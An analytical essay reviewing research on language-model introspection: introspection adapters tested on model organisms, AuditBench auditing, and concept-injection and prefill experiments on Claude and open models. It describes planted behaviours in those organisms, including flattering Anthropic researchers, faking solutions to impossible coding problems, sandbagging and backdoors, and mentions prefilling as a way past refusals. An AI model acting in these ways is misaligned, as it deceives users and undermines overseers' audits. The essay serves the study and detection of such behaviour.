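The researchers trained adapters for three sizes of Qwen3 on the same categories of behaviour, then tested them on new behaviours from those categories. The verbalization rate, the share of answers that correctly state the planted behaviour, rose from 37.7% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for the one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size.

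Larger models don't report more about themselves on their own, but they do with an adapter. The scores fit two explanations. Larger models may contain more usable information about their own behaviour, or they may simply be better at learning any new task, including matching changes in their weights to descriptions.

Training the adapter on more categories of organisms also helped. Qwen3-14B stated new behaviours of the kinds used in these experiments 20.5% of the time with one category and 64.4% of the time with seven. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off. The number of organisms mattered less. In an experiment with Llama 70B, an adapter trained on 40% of the organisms in each category did as well on AuditBench as one trained on all of them.

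A developer worried about a particular kind of failure could therefore include similar model organisms in the training set and expect good results. But this helps less with failures that nobody has thought of.

The choice of training categories can make an adapter worse. When the researchers included the organisms with benign roles, the average verbalization rate on AuditBench's more harmful behaviours was 25.6%, compared with 40.5% without them. They suspect that training on so many helpful organisms biases the adapter towards reporting harmless behaviour. If so, its reports depend on its own training as well as on the model it is applied to.

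### Behaviour already in the base model

All of these tests concern behaviour that fine-tuning added to the original model. A model's native reasons are there from the start, so Shenoy and colleagues also tested whether an adapter could report something already in the model before the adapter was trained.

The researchers used each of two AuditBench models as the starting point for a new set of model organisms. One model praises everything Anthropic researchers show it but treats other people normally, and the other fakes solutions to impossible programming problems. The organisms kept the AuditBench behaviour and gained a second one, either a harmful role or a backdoor. The researchers trained the introspection adapter to report only the second behaviour, without the DPO stage. They then removed the organisms' behaviour adapters and questioned the starting model.

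The models stated the AuditBench behaviour in 8% and 10% of their answers. When the researchers added the same behaviours after training the adapter, the rates were 22% and 26%. Without an adapter, both models had stated it in 0% of their answers, even under pressure to confess.

Rates of 8% and 10% are low, but the training discouraged these reports, because every organism had the AuditBench behaviour and the correct report always left it out. An adapter that had learned only to report how each organism differed from the others should have ignored this shared behaviour. The praise for Anthropic researchers is also so specific that lucky guesses seem unlikely to explain the result.

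This is the closest the study comes to testing native reasons, but the behaviours were still planted. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations, which may make its effects easier to find than behaviour that emerges more diffusely. A planted behaviour may therefore be much easier to report than a native one, even if it was present before the adapter's training.

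### Reports of behaviour that isn't there

The verbalization rate counts only correct descriptions of a model's behaviours. It doesn't measure false positives, and *Introspection Adapters* acknowledges that there are many. With the adapter attached, the original model, which had no planted behaviour, often produced false reports of behaviours from the training set. One common false report is that the model plays down medical emergencies and discourages people from seeking help.

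This is unsurprising given the training set, in which every model organism had a behaviour to report. The set did not include the original model, for which the right answer would have been that nothing was unusual. DPO trained the adapter to prefer true descriptions to false ones, but not to withhold a description. The researchers suggest better DPO training, calibration or a way for the adapter to abstain.

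Asking about one behaviour at a time may also help. In a further experiment, the researchers added yes-or-no questions to the training, and the adapter was more than 90% accurate at detecting whether a model had a given behaviour. But 90% accuracy isn't enough for a broad search. If an auditor asks about 100 behaviours, only one of which the model has, and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the auditor should expect about ten false alarms. Using the questions to check a short list of suspected behaviours would be more practical.

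False positives are a serious problem for anyone who wants to treat the model's self-report as evidence, but they matter less to an investigator who can test each claim on the model, as the AuditBench agent can.

### Self-knowledge or a trained decoder

The adapter may be helping a model to express what it already knows about itself. But it may instead be a decoder that has learned to translate weight changes into descriptions, in which case the knowledge belongs to the adapter. Goel and colleagues note that their method allows both readings, because attaching two adapters gives the same network in either order:

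$$(M \oplus \Delta_i) \oplus A = (M \oplus A) \oplus \Delta_i$$

On the left side of the equation, a model with a planted behaviour gains the ability to describe itself. On the right side, the researchers first train an interpreter and then add what it has to interpret. The equation doesn't show which description is better, but it helps to ask how much the adapter contributes to the self-description.

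Shenoy and colleagues tested this with much smaller adapters on Qwen3-14B. A rank-1 adapter on a single layer achieved 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter on all layers. A single bias vector, added to the residual stream at layer 20, raised the verbalization rate to 2.38 times the rate without an adapter. If that rate was below 10%, as in the scaling experiment, the vector raised it to less than 24%.

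The vector result is modest but informative. The vector is the same for every organism, so it can't contain a rule for turning one change in weights into "caution labels" and another into "tidal pools". Any information in the answer about a particular organism must come from that organism's own weights. The researchers conclude that adapters bring out an ability models already have rather than teaching them a new one.

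That counts against a pure decoder, but it doesn't show that the model detects its own behaviour. The vector might just make the model more likely to mention something odd, and the planted habit would then determine what it mentions. This would be a causal bypass, as in the "bread" example.

For the caution-label quirk, the researchers checked which words the activations at each layer favoured, as Wang and colleagues had done with their caution vector. Even without an introspection adapter, words related to the quirk appeared in the middle layers while the model answered a question about itself, then faded before the final layers. With a rank-1 adapter, the signal grew stronger and reached the output. The researchers read this as information that the model has but fails to express. However, the model adds a caution about hazards to every sentence it writes, including sentences about itself,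 and one of the places where the signal appeared was a full stop, where a caution label might come next. The model may have been about to add a label rather than describe its habit. A habit that doesn't affect answers about the model, such as choosing the cheapest home, would make a better test.

Some other results suggest that the larger adapters do part of the decoding. The false reports come from the training set, the descriptions of sandbagging copy its format, and adding benign organisms lowers the rate of correct reports about harmful ones. An adapter that only removed a model's tendency not to disclose its behaviour shouldn't have these effects. Most likely, the organism's weights supply a signal about the topic, and the adapter both strengthens that signal and adds a prior about what a report should say.

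A comparison with an outside decoder would help to measure the mixture. The decoder could be a separate copy of the original model, trained on the same organisms and correct reports to describe an organism's behaviour from its activations. If it did as well as the introspection adapter, there would be no need to credit the organism with special access to itself. AuditBench's best tool of this general kind, an activation oracle, is the one that reached 44%, but it was trained differently, so the 15-point gap can't be attributed to self-access.

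Shenoy and colleagues say they do not claim introspection in the sense used by Binder and colleagues, although the ICML abstract of *Introspection Adapters* uses the phrase "faithful introspection". The more cautious wording is right, because Binder's sense requires a model to know something about itself that nobody could work out from its training data alone. Anyone who read a few of the caution-label examples could name the habit, and nearly everything else the adapter reports correctly could also be worked out from the training data.

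## Concept vectors injected into Claude

In the experiments described so far, fine-tuning planted the cause, and the same fine-tuning could have taught the model to describe it. Concept injection removes that possibility because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran a series of these experiments on the company's Claude models and first published them in October 2025. The newest model he tested was Claude Opus 4.1.

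In most of his experiments, he asks Claude what is going on inside it, but in one he asks it to explain something it has apparently done, which is closer to what people want when they ask a chatbot to explain itself.

### Four criteria for introspective awareness

Lindsey credits a model with introspective awareness only if its description of an internal state meets four conditions. Accuracy and grounding are two of them, and the others are:

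- Internality: the state influences the description inside the network, and not by way of words the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state before or while it reports it, and doesn't just turn the state into words.

Metacognitive representation is the hardest to check, and Lindsey says he does not demonstrate it directly. He tests for it indirectly by asking the model whether it detects an injected thought. A "bread" vector can easily make the model output "bread" but not "yes", so Lindsey infers from a "yes" that the model must in some way have represented the thought's presence. He allows that it may have represented only one property of the thought, such as being out of place.

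### Making a vector and asking about it

The "all caps" vector came from a pair of prompts chosen by hand. For systematic tests, Lindsey needed a recipe that would work for any word. He gave the model the request "Tell me about trumpets" and recorded the residual stream at the last position before its reply. He then subtracted the average of the same recording for 100 other words. For a word $w$ and a given layer,

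$$v_w = h(w) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{b=1}^{100} h(b)$$

where $h(w)$ is the recording for that word and each $b$ is one of the other words. The subtraction takes away whatever all such requests have in common and leaves what is particular to trumpets. At the recorded position the model is about to start talking about trumpets, so the vector may also contain something like a plan to do so.

Lindsey made vectors for 50 words, including "dust", "secrecy" and "algorithms". He tried layers at roughly even intervals through the network, adding each vector to the layer it came from at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. He ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength.

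The prompt described a researcher who could inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and would do so on half the trials. Lindsey then asked the model whether it detected such a thought and, if it did, what the thought concerned. The injection began just before this question and lasted to the end of the answer.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. To succeed, the model being tested had to answer coherently, say that it detected an injected thought, name the right concept and report noticing the thought before it wrote the word. In one of the late-layer tests, the model first denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, remarked that this was odd and then correctly reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. This answer failed because the model could have learned about the thought by reading its own sentence.

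The grading instructions were slightly looser than this sounds. They allowed the model to mention noticing the concept "prior to, or along with" the word, and they listed "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" the concept as an acceptable answer. That answer is hard to distinguish from a bare impulse to say the word, which doesn't count as metacognitive representation. The published success rate doesn't separate such answers from clearer ones like "Yes, I detect an injected thought!"

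### How often Claude noticed

Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at its best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. Injection strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. With 50 trials, 20% is ten successes, and the 95% interval is roughly 11% to 33%. The figure probably slightly overstates the success rate, since it comes from the best of many combinations.

False positives were much rarer. None of the production models (the versions that Anthropic releases) claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials without an injection. A model with a true false-positive rate above about 3% would be unlikely to produce no false positives in 100 trials.

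A "yes" from Opus 4.1 is therefore much stronger evidence than a "no". If half of all trials contain an injection, as the prompt stated, a "yes" would mean at least an 87% chance of an injection, even with a false positive rate of 3%. A "no" could leave the chance as high as 44%, only slightly below the initial 50%, if the model answered "no" in every injection trial it failed.

Opus 4 did about as well as Opus 4.1, and both did better than the seven older models Lindsey tested. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a summary for general readers, takes this as a sign that introspection will probably improve as models do. But the evidence for a trend is weak, because success was not closely related to capability among the other models, and the models differ in so many ways that Lindsey declines to say what causes the differences in their results.

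Training after the initial stage affects performance. Base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant, claimed to detect thoughts fairly often whether or not any had been injected, and none had a success rate above its false positive rate. Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" versions of Claude, which Anthropic trains not to refuse requests. Some of these had many false positives, and Opus 4's version most often claimed to have found "apple" or "elephant". But the helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 had success rates significantly above their false positive rates. So some of the older production models may fail partly because they tend to avoid taking part in such an exercise.

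Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice", "betrayal" and "tradition", but it had some success with every kind of word Lindsey tried, including countries, famous people and verbs. Abstract concepts may stand out more in a conversation about neural networks, or the method for making the vectors may produce better ones for abstract concepts.

### What failure looked like

Even at the best settings, Opus 4.1 failed about four times in five. At low strengths it usually said it noticed nothing. Some vectors may have been too faint to notice, but the model missed others at strengths where it detected different concepts.

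At high strengths, the concept dominated the model's output. Injecting "dust" produced a description of a faint speck of dust, as if the model could see one, and injecting "vegetables" produced the statement that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Stronger injections often produced garbled text, which Lindsey calls "brain damage", so a stronger injection doesn't make the model's report better.

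In another failure, the model denied detecting a thought and then added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed", when the injected concept was "ocean". The playwright objection is that the model says "yes" only because that gives it a way to bring up the concept. This answer is some evidence against the objection, since the model brought up the concept after saying "no". Lindsey's follow-up provides more evidence against it. The model could bring up a concept there without saying "yes", and Opus 4.1 still reported detection in 18% of 50 trials.

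### Whether the vectors just produce a "yes"

An injected vector might make a model less sure of itself, so that it sometimes says "yes" when it would otherwise have said "no". The model would then have to name a thought, and the vector would supply one, so the result would look exactly like a success.

To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions to which the answer is no. Half were factual, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and the rest were about the model, such as whether it gets tired. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often.

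This control would be stronger if the questions were harder. Claude is presumably very sure that people can't breathe underwater, and a vector might change a doubtful "no" to "yes" without changing a confident one. Another of Lindsey's results gives some reason to suspect this. He asked Opus 4.1, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without telling it that he might inject anything. It said "yes" 20% of the time with no injection and 42% of the time with one. But only 2 of the 50 answers on injection trials suggested any awareness of the concept. One described "amphitheaters" echoing with thoughts, and the other said that something was happening with memory after an injection of "memories".

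When the model was already in some doubt, the injections made it say "yes" more often, but mostly without naming the right concept. It may have detected something it couldn't name, or the injections may have made it more likely to say "yes" to any question, which the 20 questions were supposed to rule out. In the main experiment the model never said "yes" without an injection, so its "no" there was probably firmer. Questions to which the model says "no" 95% of the time, rather than always, would be a fairer comparison.

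The result with the unexplained question also limits what we can conclude from the 20% about ordinary use, because a model that must be told about injected thoughts before it can report them won't give a warning without being prompted.

Lindsey also injected random vectors for comparison. They had no effect on detection until they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then Opus 4.1 claimed to notice something in only 9 of 100 trials. If the model were reacting only to the size of the disturbance, random vectors should have worked as well as concept vectors of the same size. However, a random direction may have so little effect on the later layers that a random vector disturbs the model less than a concept vector of the same size.

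The reverse of a concept vector, which has no obvious meaning either, worked about as well as the original at strength 4. With both random and reversed vectors, the thoughts that the model claimed to find, such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made these up but may still have been right that something had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, similarly found that open models could notice an injection while wrongly guessing words like "apple".

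### Telling an injected concept from a written one

The vectors come from a model reading words, so an injection might work by making the model misread its input. Claude would then be reporting a word it seemed to see in the prompt. To check this, Lindsey showed models a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and injected an unrelated concept as they read it. In one version of the prompt, he asked what word came to mind on reading the sentence, and in the other he asked the model to repeat the sentence.

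The repeated line counted as correct only if it was exact. To score the word that came to mind, a grader picked the closest match to the model's answer from ten words, one of which was the injected concept, so guessing would get that part right 10% of the time. Every model for which Lindsey reports results got both parts right at a rate well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The most effective layer in Opus 4.1 was again about two-thirds of the way through the model.

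The model could retrieve either the injected concept or the sentence, depending on which Lindsey asked for, so the concept had not replaced the sentence. He finds this unsurprising because earlier research had shown that a model's middle and late layers hold information more abstract than the words it reads. He also warns that the result may depend on the prompt's wording, since removing the instruction "Answer immediately" made the Opus models perform much worse.

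This experiment doesn't test for metacognitive representation, because a model with an urge to say "bread" would pass the first part without recognising anything. But a concept can be active in Claude without such an urge. Lindsey told models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something else, such as aquariums. Their activations matched the vector for that word more closely when he told them to think about it than when he told them not to. In Opus 4.1, but not in the older Claude 3 models, the match returned to its normal level by the last layer, which determines the model's next word.

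### A word the model did not choose

Users can write the beginning of Claude's reply, and Claude then continues as if it had written those words. This is called prefilling. People often use it to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, so models learn in training to notice and resist it.

Lindsey used prefilling to see how Claude explains a reply. He again asked what word came to mind on reading a sentence, but he wrote the answer himself. After a sentence about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall, he wrote "bread" as Claude's reply. He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude typically apologised and called it an accident, which was right in that Claude had not chosen the word.

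It could have reached this answer by comparing the word with the sentence and finding that they don't go together, as a human reader could. Or it could have used its own activations from just before the reply, which remain available to a transformer as it processes later words. If those activations contained nothing about bread, the word must have come from somewhere else.

Lindsey tried to tell these apart by changing the earlier activations without changing the conversation. He injected the "bread" vector while the model read the sentence, before the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 now said it had meant to say "bread". According to Anthropic, the model explained that it had been thinking of a short story in which "bread" came after the line about the crooked painting.

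He compared four conditions:

| Injected concept | Where he injected it | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nowhere | Claude usually disowns the word |
| The prefilled word | The sentence, before the reply | Claude disowns it less often |
| A different word | The sentence, before the reply | No comparable drop |
| The prefilled word | The follow-up question, after the reply | No comparable drop |

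The different word shows that disturbing the model isn't enough, and the last condition shows that the concept must be present before the reply. Lindsey also checked that the model could still repeat the sentence, so the injection hadn't overwritten it.

### How large the effect was

Lindsey ran the test on 50 random pairs of sentence and word, with injection strengths from 1 to 16. He measured the apology rate, the share of answers in which the model said the word was an accident. He reports the rates only in graphs, but describes the drop for Opus 4.1 as significant within a particular range of layers. The drop was largest slightly more than halfway through the network. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the biggest drops, and many other models showed smaller ones.

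The smaller drops could be due to chance, because Lindsey reports each model's largest reduction across all layers and strengths. If a model disowned the word 90% of the time regardless of what was injected, and he tried five strengths at ten layers with 50 trials each, the lowest of the 50 apology rates would probably be around 80% by chance alone. He guards against this a little by comparing the result with whichever baseline had fewer apologies. For Opus 4.1, chance is also a less likely explanation because the effect is concentrated in neighbouring layers.

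The apology rate also reflects only the model's first reaction. Lindsey cut each answer off after about 20 words or word fragments, and he counted an answer as claiming the word even if the model then took the claim back. In the "bread" answer, for example, the model offered its short story, then called the explanation bizarre and backed away from it.

### The case that Claude consulted an internal state

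The written conversation was the same in every condition and only the activations differed, so a reader could not have predicted when Claude would claim the word and when it would disown it. This meets the internality criterion more cleanly than the main experiment, where the model's own words may reveal the concept. It is also hard to see how a causal bypass would work, because a "bread" vector might well make a model talk about bread but has no obvious connection with the claim "I meant to say that".

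Lindsey suggests that the model has a mechanism for checking whether a word was likely given the model's earlier activations. Some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that fetch information from earlier positions, could compare the word that appeared with the word the model had been about to produce, which would help it detect prefills. Anthropic states the conclusion more strongly, writing that the model is "checking its internal 'intentions'" and probably does something similar in natural conditions.

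"Intentions" may be too strong a word. Lindsey injected the vector over the sentence, so the injection may have changed what the sentence meant to the model, even though the model could still repeat the sentence. If the line about the painting now seemed related to bread, "bread" would look like a reasonable reply. Claude would be judging afresh whether the word fit the sentence, but with a distorted idea of what the sentence meant. The invented short story would fit this explanation quite well, since it connects the sentence to the word.

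As with the risk vectors, one could check this by asking Claude about somebody else, such as a friend who had read the same line and answered "bread". Lindsey's interpretation would be much more convincing if the injection made Claude describe its own answer as intended without making it describe the friend's answer that way.

The difference in layers counts against the simplest version of that interpretation. Injections two-thirds of the way through Opus 4.1 were best at making the model give the injected concept as the word that came to mind. If Claude judged the prefilled word by what it had been about to say, injections there should also have worked well for fooling it, but they were not effective. Lindsey concludes that reporting a thought and checking a past output use different mechanisms. A simpler explanation may be that the heads that do the comparing sit at around 60% of the network's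 depth, in which case they can't read anything injected later. Either way, Claude seems to consult an earlier and less finished record than its final choice of word.

### The same dependence makes the explanation false

Claude said that it had meant to say "bread", but Lindsey had written the word, so the answer was not accurate. It was still grounded, because changing the activations changed the answer. Most of the experiments with trained preferences raised the opposite concern, that a report might be accurate without being grounded.

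Claude's answer was wrong because the question was about what had happened, and Claude had not said "bread". A person who had planned to sign a letter would likewise be wrong to claim a forged signature as their own. Claude may still have been right about what it was inclined to say. With the vector in place, it might have said "bread" if left alone, since the same kind of injection over the same kind of sentence often had that effect in the test with injected and written words.

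Claude's claim "I meant to say it" depended on an internal state, but the reason it gave, "I was thinking of a short story", apparently depended only on the need to make sense of that claim. Nisbett and Wilson's students did much the same when they said that their mothers used Tide. Nobody had told Claude that injections were possible, so it had little chance of giving the real reason. Still, a user who asks why a chatbot did something mostly wants the reason, and this experiment gives no example of Claude giving the right one.

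The result also suggests that such checks would miss some tampering. If a model disowns words because they don't match its earlier activations, then words that do match will pass the check. The check is therefore unlikely to detect an attacker who can roughly predict what Claude was going to say and changes it only slightly.

### Results from later Claude models

Lindsey's figures cover models up to Opus 4.1, and Anthropic notes that he did not test Sonnet 4.5. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied prefilling in later models, including Claude Opus 4.5, without injecting any vectors. They prefilled answers to harmless questions of taste, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and then asked the model whether it had written them. Opus 4.5 denied writing 9% to 35% of the prefilled answers that went against its usual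 preference, depending on how the researchers inserted them. It never denied writing its own unaltered answers.

That last figure fills a gap in Lindsey's design. Somebody else had chosen the word in all his conditions, so his experiment doesn't show whether Claude would also apologise for a word it had chosen itself if asked whether it was an accident. Opus 4.5 was right about its own answers every time here, but that result doesn't necessarily carry over to other models and settings. When Wang, Mahajan and colleagues showed Opus 4.6 transcripts of programming work, it disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful attempts.

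They also found that Opus 4.5 relied heavily on style to judge whether a passage was its own. Style is visible in the text, so the model can detect it without referring to any earlier intention. This makes it less likely that the model mainly uses Lindsey's mechanism in natural conditions. A single word like "bread" has hardly any style, and the model may use its earlier activations only when the text contains few clues.

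*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports another experiment on injected thoughts, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, which claimed that it had detected a thought, and the model then named the thought. The experiment therefore tests whether Sonnet 4.5 can name an injected concept, not whether it notices one. Without an injection, its most likely answer was "elephant".

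They used a new kind of vector. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later, on average over 1,000 texts. When they added the vector for "lightning" to the user's message, the model reported that the thought was about lightning, without having said the word earlier in its answer. Sonnet 4.5 named the right concept for most of the ones they tried.

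They then made ordinary concept vectors with Lindsey's recipe and split each into a combination of 16 of the new word vectors and a remainder. The combination accounted for only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance. When both parts were scaled to the same size, the combination led the model to name the concept nearly as often as the pure word vectors did. The remainder rarely did, even at several times the strength.

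So most of what Lindsey injected probably contributed little to Claude's ability to name the concept. The part that helped with naming is, by construction, the part that disposes a model to say the word. This makes correct naming seem somewhat like the "bread" case in the causal-bypass argument, although the word appeared only when the answer called for it. The researchers did not test which part leads a model to notice an injection. Repeating Lindsey's yes-or-no question with each part separately would show whether noticing depends on the same small component as naming.

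## Whether models report the injected concept or only an anomaly

When Claude says that it detects an injected thought about bread, it claims both that somebody has injected something and that the injected thing is bread. It could be right about both without having recognised a thought. Its state might just be odd enough to prompt a "yes", and the injected vector might then make "bread" the most likely next word. Outside researchers can't inject vectors into Claude, so they have tested these possibilities on open models.

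### A third kind of trial

Lindsey's main experiment had trials with an injection and trials without one. As Singh and colleagues point out, "my activations were changed" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model can answer perfectly by detecting either. They therefore added a third kind of trial, the gaslight condition. Here they inject nothing, but the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with, say, sushi, that sushi is life and that it must bring up sushi in every response. The two explanations now predict different answers:

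| Trial | A model that detects injections | A model that detects anything unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No injection | No injection |
| Injection | Injection | Injection |
| Gaslight | No injection | Injection |

The researchers ran two versions of the test with 32 concepts. In the first, the model could answer only that it had received an injection or that nothing had happened. In the second, they added a third option, that the prompt had been manipulated, and told the model that each kind of trial came up a third of the time.

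With two options, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B behaved much like Claude. They rarely reported an injection on normal trials and detected a fair share of the real ones. They also reported injections on gaslight trials, but this is only weak evidence by itself that they can't recognize injections, because they had no other way to report something odd. A third option gave them one, and all four models in the study still often called gaslight trials injections. With one wording of the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B classified real injections as injections and as manipulated prompts about equally often. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B had also shown the Claude-like pattern with two options, but with three its answers seemed random.

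Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity, and that the experiments give no evidence that models monitor their own activations. They leave open the possibility that models can introspect, and they accept that injection experiments show privileged access, since nobody could tell from the text alone whether the researchers had added a vector.

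The choice of layers complicates the comparison with Claude. The researchers searched for the layer and strength at which each model was most often right. For Llama-3.1-70B this was layer 2 of 80, whereas Opus 4.1 did best about two-thirds of the way through the network. At a layer as early as Llama's, the residual stream still mostly represents individual words, so adding "sushi" there may be like adding the word to the prompt. It would then be understandable for a model to attribute the injected concept to the prompt. However, the search also covered much later layers, and if Llama had been able to distinguish an injection from the prompt there, the researchers would probably have found it.

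### The requirement of second-order computation

Singh and colleagues would not have accepted even a perfect score with three options as evidence of introspection in the strong sense, which they hold requires second-order computation. A first-order representation is about something in the task, such as the topic of a text, while a second-order representation is about the model's first-order representations, for example that somebody has tampered with one of them or that the model's answer was a guess.

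They argue that depending on activations can't be what makes a report introspective, because everything a language model writes depends on them. A model that labels a film review as negative uses its activations to do so, but nobody says it has introspected on its representation of sentiment. They compare what introspection further requires to reflection in programming. Any program uses values in memory, but a reflective program can also obtain a description of those values and act on it.

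In people, the evidence for a separate second-order process comes from cases where it differs or changes while the first-order process does not. Two people can do equally well on a task even though one is much better at judging which of their own answers are right. Disturbing certain regions at the front of the brain can make people's confidence less accurate without affecting their performance. The three-option test can't provide this kind of evidence because it only measures whether the model's answers are correct.

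This is a demanding standard, and some philosophers don't apply it even to people. Some think we learn about our own minds by the same kind of inference we use on other people's. Others think we find out whether we believe something by considering whether it is true. A model could meet either of these standards more easily. Singh and colleagues say they aren't attributing the strong notion to Lindsey, who defines his criteria by what the model does. They object that readers are likely to assume it when they see a phrase like "introspective awareness".

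### Noticing without naming

Lederman and Mahowald also think that models detect something unusual, but they call this introspection. They describe it as content-agnostic, meaning that a model can detect that something has happened to it without being able to identify what. In their view, a model that names the right concept does so because the vector makes it talk about that concept.

A replication of Lindsey's experiment tested Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B with 821 concepts, including his original 50. Neither model reported an injected thought in control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so false-positive rates of a few per cent could easily have gone undetected. At the best layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%. The highest rates of correctly naming the concept at any layer were 13.9% for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. All these figures exclude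 garbled and off-topic answers.

Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, choosing "apple" in 74.8% of these cases and "dog" in 6.0%. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Qwen also answers "apple" with 97% probability when simply told to name a word. But this can't be the whole explanation for the wrong guesses of "apple", because Llama hardly ever says it in response to the same request.

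Lederman and Mahowald reason that if a model could partly read the injected concept, its mistakes should be related to it, as when someone misreads "bread" as "cake". Their grading weakens this argument. They told the grading model to be very lenient and count anything in the same semantic neighbourhood as correct, such as "cold" for "snow". A guess counted as wrong only if it had no clear connection with the injected concept, so near misses would rarely appear among the wrong guesses. The low naming rates are better evidence, because they stay low even with near misses counted as correct.

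### Yes to other questions

Lindsey checked that injections did not make Claude say "yes" to unrelated questions, most of which were easy. Lederman and Mahowald repeated this check with similar results. In one exception, Qwen with a vector added said "yes" 22.7% of the time when asked whether it had a special interest in fruits.

Lederman and Mahowald also used questions much closer to the original one. In the third-person version, the model reads a transcript in which a researcher asks another model whether it detects an injected thought, and must say whether that other model received an injection. The transcript contains no evidence either way, but Lederman and Mahowald inject a vector into the model reading it. At many layers, the models answered "yes" about as often as they did when asked about themselves. Lederman and Mahowald attribute this to a bias towards "yes" in this kind of set-up,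 and their later experiments concentrate on layers 20 to 35 of Qwen, where it answered "yes" much more often about itself than about the other model. They have changed their interpretation of this control since an earlier version of the paper, so it is evidently hard to interpret.

The bias persisted even in those layers. At one of the stronger settings, Qwen claimed 29% of the time that it had hands and could feel them, after the researchers said they might switch on that sensation. It said "yes" 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it gave either of these answers, so the bias does not seem to explain all of its detection claims, but a fair number of the "yes" answers may come from the set-up.

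The third-person answers could also come from a model that does notice a disturbance but attributes it to the only injection under discussion, the other model's. That would be a mistake about where the disturbance is located, much like calling a gaslight trial an injection.

### Moving naming and noticing separately

If noticing and naming depend on different processes, it should be possible to change one more than the other. Lederman and Mahowald first tested this with a hint. They replaced the model's reply to the explanation of the experiment, which was "Ok" in the original protocol, with the name of the concept, such as "Bread." When a concept was injected, the hint raised naming more than noticing at every layer. The largest gains for Qwen were 17.7 percentage points for naming and 11.4 for noticing. The larger gain in naming is unsurprising because the hint supplies a candidate name,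 but it does show that naming can improve substantially while noticing changes less.

Next they stopped the injection just before Qwen began its answer. Qwen detected about as many injections as before but named the right concept less often, which suggests that much of the naming depends on continued steering. But this drop appeared only for injections from about the middle of the network onwards. There was no significant difference at layers 20 to 40, which include the layers where Qwen's reports about itself stood out most clearly from its other "yes" answers. At those layers, naming the concept can't depend much on the vector being present during the answer. It may still depend on how the vector changed the model's activations during the question, since those activations remain available while the model writes.

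Lederman and Mahowald also measured when each kind of guess appeared. Wrong guesses came around word 12 of the answer. Correct ones came around word 15 with injections at layer 20 and around word 43 with injections at layer 35. They suggest that Qwen says "apple" by default unless the vector has had time to steer it to a different guess. But correct guesses would also come later if the model were slowly working out a faint concept.

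### The steering-only baseline

How often would a vector have produced its own word anyway? Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, measured this in six vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In the basic version, the model sees a plain grey image and fills in three lines: the main object it sees, whether it received an injected thought, and what the thought was. The researchers add the vector only while the model gives its answer. They scale it to the size of the activations,

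$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \hat{v}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the concept vector with its length set to 1. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the added vector is a fifth as long as the activation vector it changes.

Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 44.7% of trials. In 34.7% it also named the right concept and did not claim to see it in the image. It gave 3 false alarms in 972 trials without an injection, and never reported an injection when given random vectors of the same strength. The researchers chose the layer and strength using 50 of the 150 concepts. The success rate on the other 100 was 33.0%, so the result isn't just the best of many attempts.

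For the steering-only baseline, the researchers keep the image and the injection but use a prompt that asks for the main object and the first word that comes to mind, without mentioning thoughts or injections. If the model names the concept as often as before, there is no reason to think the question about injected thoughts made it consult its own state. The table shows the rates for the five models that followed this prompt. The rates include only answers that contain the exact concept word, so Gemma's score is slightly lower than the 34.7% above.

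| Model | Reports an injection | Names the concept when asked about thoughts | Names it from steering alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.7% | 21.3% |

Qwen3-VL-8B fits the content-agnostic account well. It detected 92 of 150 injections but named only 5 of the concepts, fewer than the 13 it produced under steering alone. That difference could be chance, but there is no sign that asking the model about its thoughts helped it name the concepts.

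Gemma-3-27B fits this account much less well, because when it reported an injection, it also named the right concept about 78% of the time, and steering alone rarely made it produce the word. So it seems wrong to say that language models in general detect injections without identifying their content. Size doesn't obviously explain the difference, since Gemma is much smaller than the two models that repeatedly answered "apple".

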